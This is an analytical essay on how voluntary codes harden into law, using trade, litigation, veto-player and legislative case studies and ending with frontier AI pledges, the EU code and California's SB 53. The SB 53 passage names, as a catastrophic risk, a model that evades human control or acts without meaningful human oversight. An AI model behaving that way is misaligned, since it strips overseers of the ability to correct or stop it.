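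Balleisen and colleagues mostly selected cases in which some change followed a crisis, so the volume has the same selection problem as most histories of hardening. They acknowledge that crises are neither sufficient nor necessary for regulatory change. They tentatively cite mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises without significant regulatory change. Conversely, Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

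Whether a crisis led to "no change" depends on what a researcher counts. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress reorganized the Federal Emergency Management Agency and gave it new responsibilities. A researcher studying how government prepares for disasters would count that as a substantial response, but one studying whether builders or local authorities face stricter rules about flood risk would not.

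## Trade harmonization and litigation as triggers

A voluntary standard can gain legal weight without a disaster or a missed target. Governments can sign a trade agreement that refers to the standard, or someone can sue a company that fell short of it. Conflicting local laws and large damages claims can lead companies that usually resist regulation to ask for a statute.

### Food standards and the hormones dispute

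The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, began issuing recommendations in the 1960s. By 1993 it had set 3,019 limits for pesticide residues, which governments could adopt or ignore. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) took effect in January 1995. It governs national rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as contaminated food and disease. Article 3.1 requires governments to "base" those rules on international standards where they exist, with some exceptions. Codex standards remained recommendations, but a government that departed from one could now face a WTO complaint.

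The first major dispute was over a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American and Canadian farmers used. Codex members seldom hold recorded votes, but in July 1995 they voted 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards that accepted five of the hormones. The close vote fits Shaffer and Pollack's observation that Codex became more contentious once its standards could affect trade disputes. But members had also divided over hormones in a 1991 vote, so the agreement can't be the only reason for the split.

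The United States and Canada brought complaints in 1996, and a panel ruled against Europe in August 1997. It held that a national rule is "based on" an international standard only if the two provide the same level of protection. According to a University of Reading summary, the panel found the Codex standards to be mandatory.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's interpretation that "based on" means "conform to", for three reasons. In ordinary language, a rule can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The negotiators had also used the two terms in different paragraphs, presumably on purpose. Finally, the agreement treats common standards as a future goal, while the panel's interpretation would have made the Codex recommendations binding immediately. The Appellate Body said it would need much more specific treaty language before assuming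 that governments had accepted such a heavy obligation.

The ruling leaves a government with three options:

| National rule | Legal position if another government complains |
|---|---|
| Conforms fully to the Codex standard | WTO judges presume that the rule is lawful, though the complainant can rebut this |
| Adopts some elements of the standard | No presumption, but the complainant must first make a case against the rule |
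| Sets a higher level of protection | Lawful if a risk assessment reasonably supports the rule |

Europe had a right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provided, but it lost the WTO case because its risk assessment did not adequately support its ban on hormone-treated beef. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorized the United States and Canada to retaliate with higher tariffs on European goods worth about US$117 million and C$11 million a year.

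Codex standards therefore hardened indirectly. A government that copies one gains legal protection, and the Appellate Body observed that copying "for practical purposes, converts it into a municipal standard", meaning a national one. Delegation also increased, since WTO judges can now examine a government's reasons for departing from a standard. The treaty and the ruling prove these legal effects, but they don't show how many governments changed their food laws as a result. A country might have adopted a Codex limit without the agreement, because it has few toxicologists or because foreign buyers demand it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare adoption before and after 1995, ideally in countries inside and outside the WTO.

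### Why firms ask for one national law

When laws differ within a country, industries that trade across it can come to support national legislation. In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that the car and soft coal industries helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws in the United States. Both industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this explanation "defensive preemption theory". Preemption means that national law displaces state or local law.

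An invented example shows why firms want preemption along with the national law. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 cars, 10 of them in a state that requires pollution controls costing $10 per car. The other states require nothing. Building a separate version for the strict state costs another $60, so the manufacturer pays $160 in total. Any uniform national standard costing less than $1.60 per car would save it money.

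A national minimum that lets states go further would not help the manufacturer. If the minimum costs $1 per car, the manufacturer pays $90 for the cars it sells elsewhere on top of the original $160. It gains only if the national law also stops states from setting stricter rules.

Now suppose other states copy the strict one until their rules cover 60 of the 100 cars. The manufacturer's costs rise to $660, so it would accept a national standard costing up to $6.60 per car. As strict state laws spread, industry will accept a tougher national law, but still one weaker than the $10 rule it replaces.

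Firms that only wanted uniformity would also object to state rules that were equally strict but incompatible, and would accept a demanding national standard to remove the differences. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* contends that companies almost always complain about a "patchwork" of state laws when the state requirements are tougher than federal law. Another critic of preemption, writing in The American Prospect (2017), warns that an industry could persuade Congress to create a weak program that displaces strong state ones. Both sources favor stricter regulation, but the example suggests that firms would behave this way even if their complaints about the cost of differing rules were sincere.

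### Car emissions

Starting with the 1963 model year, American car makers fitted cars nationwide with a device to control crankcase fumes, before any federal law required it. Congress authorized national emissions standards in 1965. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, the industry publicly argued that car pollution was an urban problem that did not justify costly national controls. The entry adds that, in retrospect, the industry clearly preferred one national standard to a patchwork of different ones, but this is an inference about motive that contradicts the companies' public statements.

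The record for 1967 is better. According to the National Academies, Congress heard that California had adopted its own standards and that several other states were preparing to follow. Manufacturers told lawmakers that the way cars were produced required a single national standard. Congress then preempted state standards for new cars but allowed California to apply for a waiver. A House committee had removed this exception, but the full House restored it by a large margin, according to Stanford University. The industry therefore won most of what it wanted, but not in California.

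OpenJurist's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1979 appeals court ruling, describes how Congress tightened the national law in 1970, requiring cuts of 90% in two of the main pollutants from cars by 1975 and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress later postponed the deadlines but left preemption and California's waiver essentially unchanged. A firm that seeks a mild national law to escape strict state laws thus risks Congress tightening that law later. The industry did not get full uniformity either, because twelve other states later aligned their standards with California's.

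The 1967 hearings record what the manufacturers asked for and the reason they gave, but don't prove that Congress would have done nothing without the request. Smog was a growing public concern, and lawmakers might have passed a national standard over the industry's objections. Preemption is stronger evidence of industry influence than the standards are, because people who wanted cleaner air had little reason to stop states from setting stricter standards.

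Johnston offers a rival explanation for federal environmental law in general. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulation and gained an advantage by imposing minimum air standards on less polluted states. This explanation fits national minimums for factories, which raise costs in places that compete for investment. It fits the 1967 ceiling on car standards less well, since a ceiling restrains the states that want stricter standards.

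### Climate law and chemicals

DeShazo and Freeman applied the theory to climate change in 2007. Several states had capped power plant emissions, planned trading schemes or regulated cars while the federal government did little. Industry responded by seeking uniform federal rules that would preempt state ones. Environmental groups, unsatisfied with state measures alone, also wanted federal action. DeShazo and Freeman called this overlap "the regulatory sweet spot" and expected federal climate legislation to follow soon. They expected it to include a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits.

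The House passed such a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The theory correctly identified who would ask for a law but overestimated how much their requests would help it pass. Both sides wanted federal legislation but disagreed about how strict it should be and how much state law it should displace. Johnston's theory offers a more direct explanation for the failure, which is that most states expected to lose from a climate law in the short and medium term.

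In chemicals, a similar demand did contribute to a statute. According to Inside EPA's *Attorneys Seek Preemption As States Remain Active On Chemicals* (2025), a primary reason industry took part in reforming the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was to preempt a patchwork of state policies. Congress passed the reform with bipartisan support in 2016. States continued to regulate chemicals, and by 2025 industry lawyers were asking Congress to clarify the preemption clauses.

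Firms can also get relief from state laws without accepting a national law in exchange. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel federal approval of California's rule phasing out sales of new gasoline cars, and it did not replace the rule with a national one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate pulls plug on California's gas car ban*, which approves of the decision, reports a Senate vote of 51–46. Strict state laws therefore give industry a reason to go to Congress, but they lead to a national statute only if supporters of regulation can block preemption that comes without one.

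### Soft law as a measure of due care

Litigation can give a voluntary norm legal force when courts treat it as evidence of due care, or when courts or agencies punish false claims of compliance. The risk of being sued can also make companies prefer a statute. These three effects influence hardening differently, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Milieudefensie v. Shell is an example of litigation as a trigger. In 2019 the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth sued the oil company with the support of more than 17,000 citizens. In May 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and also required the company to make its best efforts to reduce those of its suppliers and customers.

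No Dutch statute required this cut. The country's civil code makes people and companies liable for breaching unwritten standards of proper conduct, and the judges had to decide what those standards required of Shell. They drew on human rights law, climate science and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which they described as soft law. Shell had said that it supported the principles, but the court considered this irrelevant because they were so widely endorsed that they could guide its interpretation whether or not Shell supported them.

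In November 2024 an appeals court overturned the order. TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* reports that the court still acknowledged Shell's "responsibility to reduce its emissions". But the judges found too little scientific agreement on the percentage that an individual company should meet. The district court had taken its 45% from research on what the whole world needed to achieve. The Guiding Principles could support a general duty, but they contain no emissions targets, so they could not settle how large Shell's cut should be.

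Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the parties on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeals court should have treated the different scientific estimates as a range and chosen a figure within it, according to the campaigners' account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. Shell argued in writing, among other things, that other companies would supply any oil and gas it stopped selling, according to its opponents' summary in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*. Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in mid-October. A ruling is expected in spring 2027, according to Head Topics' *Shell vs Milieudefensie*.

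The court's published reasons show that soft law played a part in the 2021 judgment, but not whether the court would have found the same duty using only human rights law and climate science. Such a judgment binds only the companies in the case, at least until other courts follow it. Milieudefensie has since filed a second suit, this one asking for a halt to new oil and gas fields, which suggests that it sees litigation as a way to impose duties that legislators haven't.

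### False claims of compliance

In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using suppliers in Asia that underpaid workers and exposed them to dangerous conditions. Nike's agreement with its suppliers required them to obey local laws on wages, overtime and safety. The company answered the accusations in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike, alleging that these answers were false and broke the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising.

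Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech therefore barred the suit. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It classified the statements as commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The lower courts had dismissed the suit at an early stage, so the state Supreme Court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false, only that Kasky could try to prove they were.

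The US Supreme Court agreed to review Nike v. Kasky but dismissed the case in June 2003 without ruling on the main question. The parties settled that September, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a voluntary body that monitors factories. The lawsuit therefore funded a soft-law scheme but created no new duty towards factory workers.

Liability for false claims can also make companies say less. After the 2002 ruling, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for that year and did not resume public reporting until 2005. When a company reports less, outsiders find it harder to check whether it is keeping its promises. In November 2004, California voters narrowed the law by approving a measure that required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Kasky had sued on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own, so he could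 not have brought the same case afterwards.

### Liability as a motive for seeking a statute

The third effect is that the risk of lawsuits can lead companies to support legislation they would usually resist. Suppose a company expects to pay 50 in damages under existing law. If a statute costs 30 to obey and reduces expected damages to 10, the company's total falls to 40, so it should support the statute. If the statute gives no protection from lawsuits, the total could rise to as much as 80, and the company should oppose it. On this theory, companies will bargain for protection from lawsuits and withdraw their support if they don't get it.

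Negotiations over cigarettes in the United States provide the best evidence, because the terms changed while the companies were still taking part. Cigarette makers had adopted a voluntary advertising code in 1964 and had long fought federal regulation. By 1997 about 40 states had sued them to recover the cost of treating smokers. That June the largest companies agreed on a proposed settlement with state attorneys general. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration and pay penalties if youth smoking did not fall by set amounts. In return, Congress would pass a law ending the states' suits and class actions, barring punitive damages for past conduct and capping yearly payments to people who sued.

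In April 1998 a Senate committee approved a bill that raised the tobacco companies' cost to about $516 billion and removed much of their protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support within days and campaigned against it. In June, supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. That November the companies signed a contract with 46 states that settled the states' claims and restricted the companies' marketing, so some of the advertising limits became binding without a federal statute.

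This is fairly strong evidence that liability can make firms willing to accept regulation, because the companies made an expensive offer in writing and abandoned it when the protection shrank. It is weaker evidence about how much the protection mattered, because the price rose at the same time. It also gives little support to the idea that liability produces statutes, since the bill failed. When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it included no comparable protection. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported that law while its main rivals opposed it. It may have expected advertising limits to protect its market share, a motive unrelated to lawsuits.

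Existing statutes can also protect companies from lawsuits. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law suits over power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority to regulate those emissions. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding behind its greenhouse gas rules, mainly on the ground that it lacked that authority. According to Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026), states are likely to try to fill the gap. The Supreme Court is also considering whether Boulder, Colorado, and two counties can seek compensation from ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law. If companies lose the protection of federal regulation, the theory predicts that some will ask Congress for a new statute.

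Their public support for one might not mean that they wanted it to pass. In 2017 ExxonMobil, Shell and other oil companies backed a plan for a national carbon tax that included protection from climate lawsuits. The plan's sponsors dropped the protection in 2019, but the companies, unlike the cigarette makers, did not withdraw their support. Supporting a tax that Congress was unlikely to pass carried little risk for them, however. In 2021 an ExxonMobil lobbyist was secretly recorded saying that the company's support for a carbon tax gave it a talking point and that such a tax would not happen. The company's chief executive said the remarks did not represent its position.

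## Veto points and codes that stay voluntary

Many codes stay voluntary even after a scandal, a critical official report or an industry's own request for a statute, often because someone whose agreement was required to make the law refused to give it. A person or body that can block a law this way is a veto player, and the stage at which it can do so is a veto point.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players grow more numerous, disagree more with one another, and become more united internally. A constitution creates some veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Others are the parties in a governing coalition.

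### A law on a line

Suppose a line measures how strict regulation is, with the existing voluntary code at 0. Each veto player has an ideal point, the strictness it would choose alone. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, assumes that a player prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal point. A player whose ideal point i is above 0 therefore prefers any law between 0 and 2i to the code.

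If current policy is at 0 and three veto players have ideal points of 2, 5 and 8, the first accepts laws between 0 and 4, the second between 0 and 10, and the third between 0 and 16. Only laws between 0 and 4 satisfy all three. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that can replace current policy its winset.

| Situation | Ideal points | Laws that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2, 5 and 8 | Between 0 and 4 |
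| The strictest player becomes much stricter | 2, 5 and 20 | Between 0 and 4 |
| One player is content with the code | 0, 5 and 8 | None |
| An event moves that player slightly | 1, 5 and 8 | Between 0 and 2 |

The model predicts that statutes will usually be weak and close to current practice, because the most reluctant player sets the limit. A disaster that only makes existing supporters of a law angrier has no effect. Tsebelis makes a similar point about constitutions in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025). In his example, three of seven legislators move further right than anyone stood before. An amendment that needs six votes still fails, because the legislator with the deciding vote has not moved.

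Within the winset, the player who writes the bill has an advantage. If the player at 8 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a law just below 4, the strictest that the player at 2 will accept. If the player at 2 writes the bill, it will propose 2. The same veto players can therefore produce a law about twice as strict when the player at 8 writes the bill.

The model also implies that a law can be hard to remove once it passes. If the law is at 4, the player at 2 would like to weaken it, but the players at 5 and 8 would refuse. Opponents therefore have good reason to stop a law before it passes.

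In three cases, a trigger was present but somebody refused:

| Subject of the code | Trigger | Point of refusal | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food marketing to children | Rising obesity and a request from Congress for standards | A spending bill in December 2011 | The Republican majority in the House, with the Senate and president accepting |
| UK press conduct | Phone hacking and a public inquiry | The decision to bring section 40 into force | Government ministers |
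| Disinformation in Australia | A critical report by the media regulator | The Senate in November 2024 | The conservative opposition, the Greens and other senators |

### Food marketing to children

In 2006 ten American food companies started the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, a voluntary program in which each company followed its own nutrition standards. By 2011 it had 17 members, which accounted for 75% of food and drink advertising to children, according to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on the Interagency Working Group* (2011).

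In 2009 Congress told four federal agencies to recommend standards for marketing food to anyone aged 17 or under. Senators from both parties led the effort, and the report was due by 15 July 2010. Childhood obesity had been rising for three decades, and the Institute of Medicine had found strong evidence that television advertising influences what children under 12 want and eat.

The agencies missed that deadline and published a draft, *Preliminary Proposed Nutrition Principles to Guide Industry Self-Regulatory Efforts*, on 28 April 2011. Companies would have been free to ignore the principles. The agencies received about 29,000 comments, more than 28,000 of them from write-in campaigns supporting the proposal. The Association of National Advertisers nevertheless called the proposal "backdoor regulation". RPC's *Reg Spotlight* (2011), a House Republican briefing, objected that by calling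 the principles voluntary, the agencies avoided the cost-benefit analysis a regulation would require.

The industry responded with uniform nutrition standards that its members would meet before 2014. The FTC considered them much stronger than the companies' earlier pledges. In October 2011 it told Congress that the agencies planned major concessions. They would no longer apply the guidelines to most marketing to adolescents, for example, or ask companies to remove cartoon characters from packaging.

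Congress stopped the revised version too. According to May (2011), in *Congress Restricts Funds for FTC Report on Food Marketing to Children*, it approved a spending law on 17 December 2011 that barred the FTC from using the money to complete the report unless the agencies complied with Executive Order 13563. That order requires agencies to assess a regulation's costs and benefits. Food Safety News' *Congress to Kids Drop Dead* argued that the order applied only to formal rules, so the FTC could probably have published anyway. The agencies never issued a final report, and Congress repeated the restriction in the 2014 spending law, according to Nestle (2014), in *Congress on curbing food marketing to kids*.

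Republicans won control of the House between the request and the refusal. An FTC spokeswoman quoted in Next TV's *Appropriations Bill Delays FTC Food Marketing Guidelines* said Congress had "clearly changed its mind".

This case doesn't fit the simple model well. The agencies needed no new law to publish guidelines, so their opponents had to change the law to stop them. The Democrats held the Senate and the presidency and could have blocked that change. But the ban was part of a bill that Congress had to pass to avoid a government shutdown, so rejecting the ban meant rejecting the whole bill. The model cannot represent that choice because it has only one line.

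The threat of official guidelines probably did affect the industry, since companies tightened their own code while the draft was pending.

### Press regulation in the United Kingdom

In July 2011 the British public learned that the *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The paper closed, and the government set up an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. Newspapers then regulated themselves through the Press Complaints Commission. In his report of 29 November 2012, Leveson proposed a new self-regulatory body, independent of the industry, with legal incentives for publishers to join.

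Parliament created one such incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. As a speaker explained in Parallel Parliament's *Media Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2023), a publisher that had not joined an approved regulator could have to pay its opponent's legal costs even if it won. Members would be protected from this.

Suppose a publisher and the person suing it each spend £200,000. In English courts the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, so a publisher that won would get most of its £200,000 back. Section 40 would have kept joining the system voluntary, but a publisher that stayed out could have won and still had to pay the full £400,000.

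Section 40 could take effect only when ministers set a date, and they never did. One early obstacle was that no regulator had official approval until the Press Recognition Panel approved Impress in October 2016. Most national newspapers had joined a rival body, IPSO, which did not seek approval. MediaWrites, a legal blog, reports that publishers distrusted Impress partly because much of its funding came from a trust associated with Max Mosley, a critic of the press.

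By then the Conservatives were governing alone, and they promised in their 2017 manifesto to repeal section 40. Culture Secretary Matt Hancock confirmed the plan in March 2018, but Parliament did not repeal the section until it passed the *Media Act 2024*, which became law on 24 May 2024. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Recognition Report* (2025), the government rushed the repeal through just before a general election and Labour reversed its earlier position to support it.

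The government's stated reason for repealing section 40, in *Media Bill supporting documents*, was that it could have "a chilling effect on the freedom of the press". Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, called section 40 one of the most "odious and shameful" laws of the democratic age. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* reports an accusation in the House of Lords that the repeal resulted from a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners, but the accusation alone is weak evidence of a deal.

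The United Kingdom should be an easy place to turn a code into law, and also to repeal that law later, because it has few veto players. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, counts only one, since the governing party normally controls Parliament. Broad agreement between parties produced section 40 in 2013, but a later government that disliked it could leave it unused.

Parliament had also created a veto point by letting ministers choose when section 40 would take effect. Whitmey (2018), in *Leveson section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act*, argued that the section belonged to an integrated scheme, so ministers should not have treated its commencement as a matter of policy. The House of Lords gave ministers more freedom in a 1995 case brought by the Fire Brigades Union, holding that a minister must keep under review whether to bring a provision into force but has no duty to do so by a particular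 date.

Whether Norway's law on company boards took effect depended on an official count of compliance, so ministers would have found it harder to justify refusing to bring it into force. Section 40 had no such test, and the first regulator won approval years after the phone hacking.

### Australia's disinformation code

In February 2021 an Australian industry association, DIGI, launched a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation. Its first signatories included Google, Facebook, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Australia's media regulator, ACMA, reviewed the code that June and found weaknesses in its scope and in the companies' reporting. ACMA asked for powers to collect information from platforms and, if voluntary measures proved inadequate, to enforce codes and set binding standards.

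The conservative Coalition government published the report in March 2022 and promised legislation, but lost the election in May. The new Labor government released a draft bill in June 2023. It revised the draft after strong criticism, and in September 2024 it introduced a bill that would have given ACMA the powers it wanted. A platform that broke a binding standard could have faced a fine of up to 5% of its global turnover.

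The House of Representatives passed the bill on 7 November 2024, but Labor held only 25 of the 76 seats in the Senate. The Coalition opposed the bill as a threat to free speech, and the Greens and several other senators also opposed it. On 24 November Communications Minister Michelle Rowland announced that the government was abandoning the bill because it could not pass the Senate.

The Coalition had promised a law on the same subject while in government. The two proposals were not identical, so it may have had real objections to Labor's version. It was also now in opposition, and an opposition party can have reasons to reject a law it would otherwise accept. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) points out that opposition parties find it difficult to claim credit for a government's proposals.

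The Greens' position is harder to explain with the simple model. They wanted tougher regulation of technology companies, and a player at 8 should prefer a law at 3 to a code at 0. But they objected that the bill left too much power with the platforms' owners and exempted established news media. These objections were about what the law would regulate as well as how strict it would be, so they can't be represented on a single line.

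### Other conditions that keep codes voluntary

The three cases also support four other explanations, though not equally well:

- **Divided responsibility among departments.** This mattered most in the American case. The FTC's commissioners had to vote on the final report, and the health and agriculture departments also had to approve it, so each could delay or weaken it before it reached Congress. Divisions inside the European Commission similarly weakened the threat behind the PVC recycling agreement. In Britain, by contrast, one department could have brought section 40 into force.
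- **Constitutional limits.** A court that can strike down a law on constitutional grounds is itself a veto player. The FTC acknowledged that some forms of regulation could raise concerns under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. CSPI's *Facts and myths about IWG proposed voluntary standards*, from a consumer group, replied that a report nobody could enforce had no effect on speech rights. In Australia, the High Court has recognized an implied freedom of political communication since 1992. No court ruled on either proposal, so constitutional limits could have influenced the outcome only through what lawmakers expected or through the arguments they gave opponents.
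- **Industry control of information.** Australia provides the clearest evidence, because ACMA relied on what platforms chose to report and the failed bill would have let it demand more. The American agencies were better informed, since the FTC had already studied how companies spent more than $1.6 billion on marketing food to children in one year. In Britain the government held back relevant information. According to Inforrm (2024), a media law blog, someone requested the evidence behind the claim that section 40 could ruin publishers financially. The Information Commissioner ordered the culture department to release a 2016 analysis, but the answer came only in November 2024, six months after the repeal.
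- **Loss of attention.** Britain fits this explanation best, because more than a decade passed between the phone hacking scandal and the repeal. Interest had not disappeared altogether, however. In May 2018 the House of Commons rejected a proposal for a further inquiry into the press by only nine votes, 304 to 295. In the American case, opponents had already begun trying to block the guidelines within two months of the draft, so organized opposition explains the outcome better than fading interest does.

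Because all three cases are failures, they can't show how much any of these conditions reduces the chance of a statute.

### Testing the theory

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, first published in 1999, Tsebelis tested his theory on significant labor laws in Western Europe. Governments passed fewer of these laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically, but the study covered only 75 laws.

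Angelova and colleagues used a much larger sample of about 5,600 social, labor, economic and tax reforms in 13 Western European countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Across all governments, ideological distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any party left, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance rose from its lowest to its highest level.

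This makes sense if only some governing parties can block a law. A coalition with votes to spare can pass a law without one of its members, while a minority government also needs votes from the opposition. Counting governing parties therefore misidentifies the veto players in many countries. In Australia, for example, the senators who stopped the disinformation bill were all outside the government.

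Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced 21–26% more reforms in recession years, depending on the statistical model. This supports the idea that crises lead to policy change, but the reforms included deregulation as well as new rules, and the study did not track voluntary codes.

Evidence from the United States is less favorable to the theory. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis answers that the Senate's 60-vote rule usually forces important bills to win support from both parties either way. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known.

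Some statutes are also much stronger than the prediction of weak laws suggests. Before 2002, the American accounting profession largely oversaw the auditors of public companies itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, the House passed a fairly mild reform bill. In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom revealed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. A month later, Congress passed the much stricter Sarbanes–Oxley Act by 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate, although different parties controlled the two chambers. The act created a new body with the power to inspect and punish auditors.

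Tsebelis's theory allows for this, because large changes are possible when every veto player wants to move a long way in the same direction. The WorldCom scandal seems to have changed the positions of even reluctant lawmakers. But if researchers infer the players' positions only from the final vote, the theory can explain any result. They need evidence from before the vote, such as the Conservatives' 2017 promise to repeal section 40.

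On 28 November 2024, four days after the Australian government gave up on its disinformation bill, the Senate voted 34–19 to require social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. This was a big change from existing practice, because most large platforms had set their own minimum age at 13, yet the Coalition supported it. The Senate's power to refuse is therefore not enough to explain why the disinformation bill failed. The outcomes differed because senators viewed the two proposals differently.

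Lawmakers can also win over a reluctant player by offering something else it wants. The 2016 chemicals reform gave industry some protection from differing state laws, and the 2005 electricity law made reliability standards mandatory as part of a much broader energy bill. These trades allow stricter rules than the one-line model predicts. Opponents of regulation used the same method in the American food marketing case.

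Disagreement among veto players also gives agencies and courts more room to harden norms themselves. Suppose three veto players have ideal points of 0, 5 and 8, so no statute can pass. If an agency with existing powers sets a binding rule at 4, the player at 0 cannot repeal it without the others. *The Threat of Law* (Perkins 2016) describes how the US Treasury did something similar by issuing notices against companies that moved their headquarters abroad to cut taxes. The Treasury may have lacked the authority to issue them, but the notices discouraged such moves, at least for a time, and left Congress to change the policy or accept it.

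## How frontier AI commitments have entered law

By the end of 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to do things that the leading companies already did voluntarily. The European Union had passed a statute first and then written a voluntary code to explain it. The US federal government had obtained two sets of pledges but passed no comparable statute.

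### Pledges and company frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. For example, they promised to test models before release, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, and guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it). Eight more companies joined that September. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they complied. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

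That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement lasted only about a year.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

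Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will then apply. Companies could rewrite these documents at any time.

### The European code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

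The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details these duties. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. They also write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Breaking the act can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

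Few other governments outside the United States and China have gone this far. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, so the more precise texts tended to lack legal force.

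### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after critics objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The legislature openly based SB 53 on what companies were already doing. It found that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that some developers did not report enough to protect the public. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

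A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

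The law sets these deadlines:

| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at release |
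| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification | 30 days |
| Risk assessment of the company's own use of its models | Send the state a summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |

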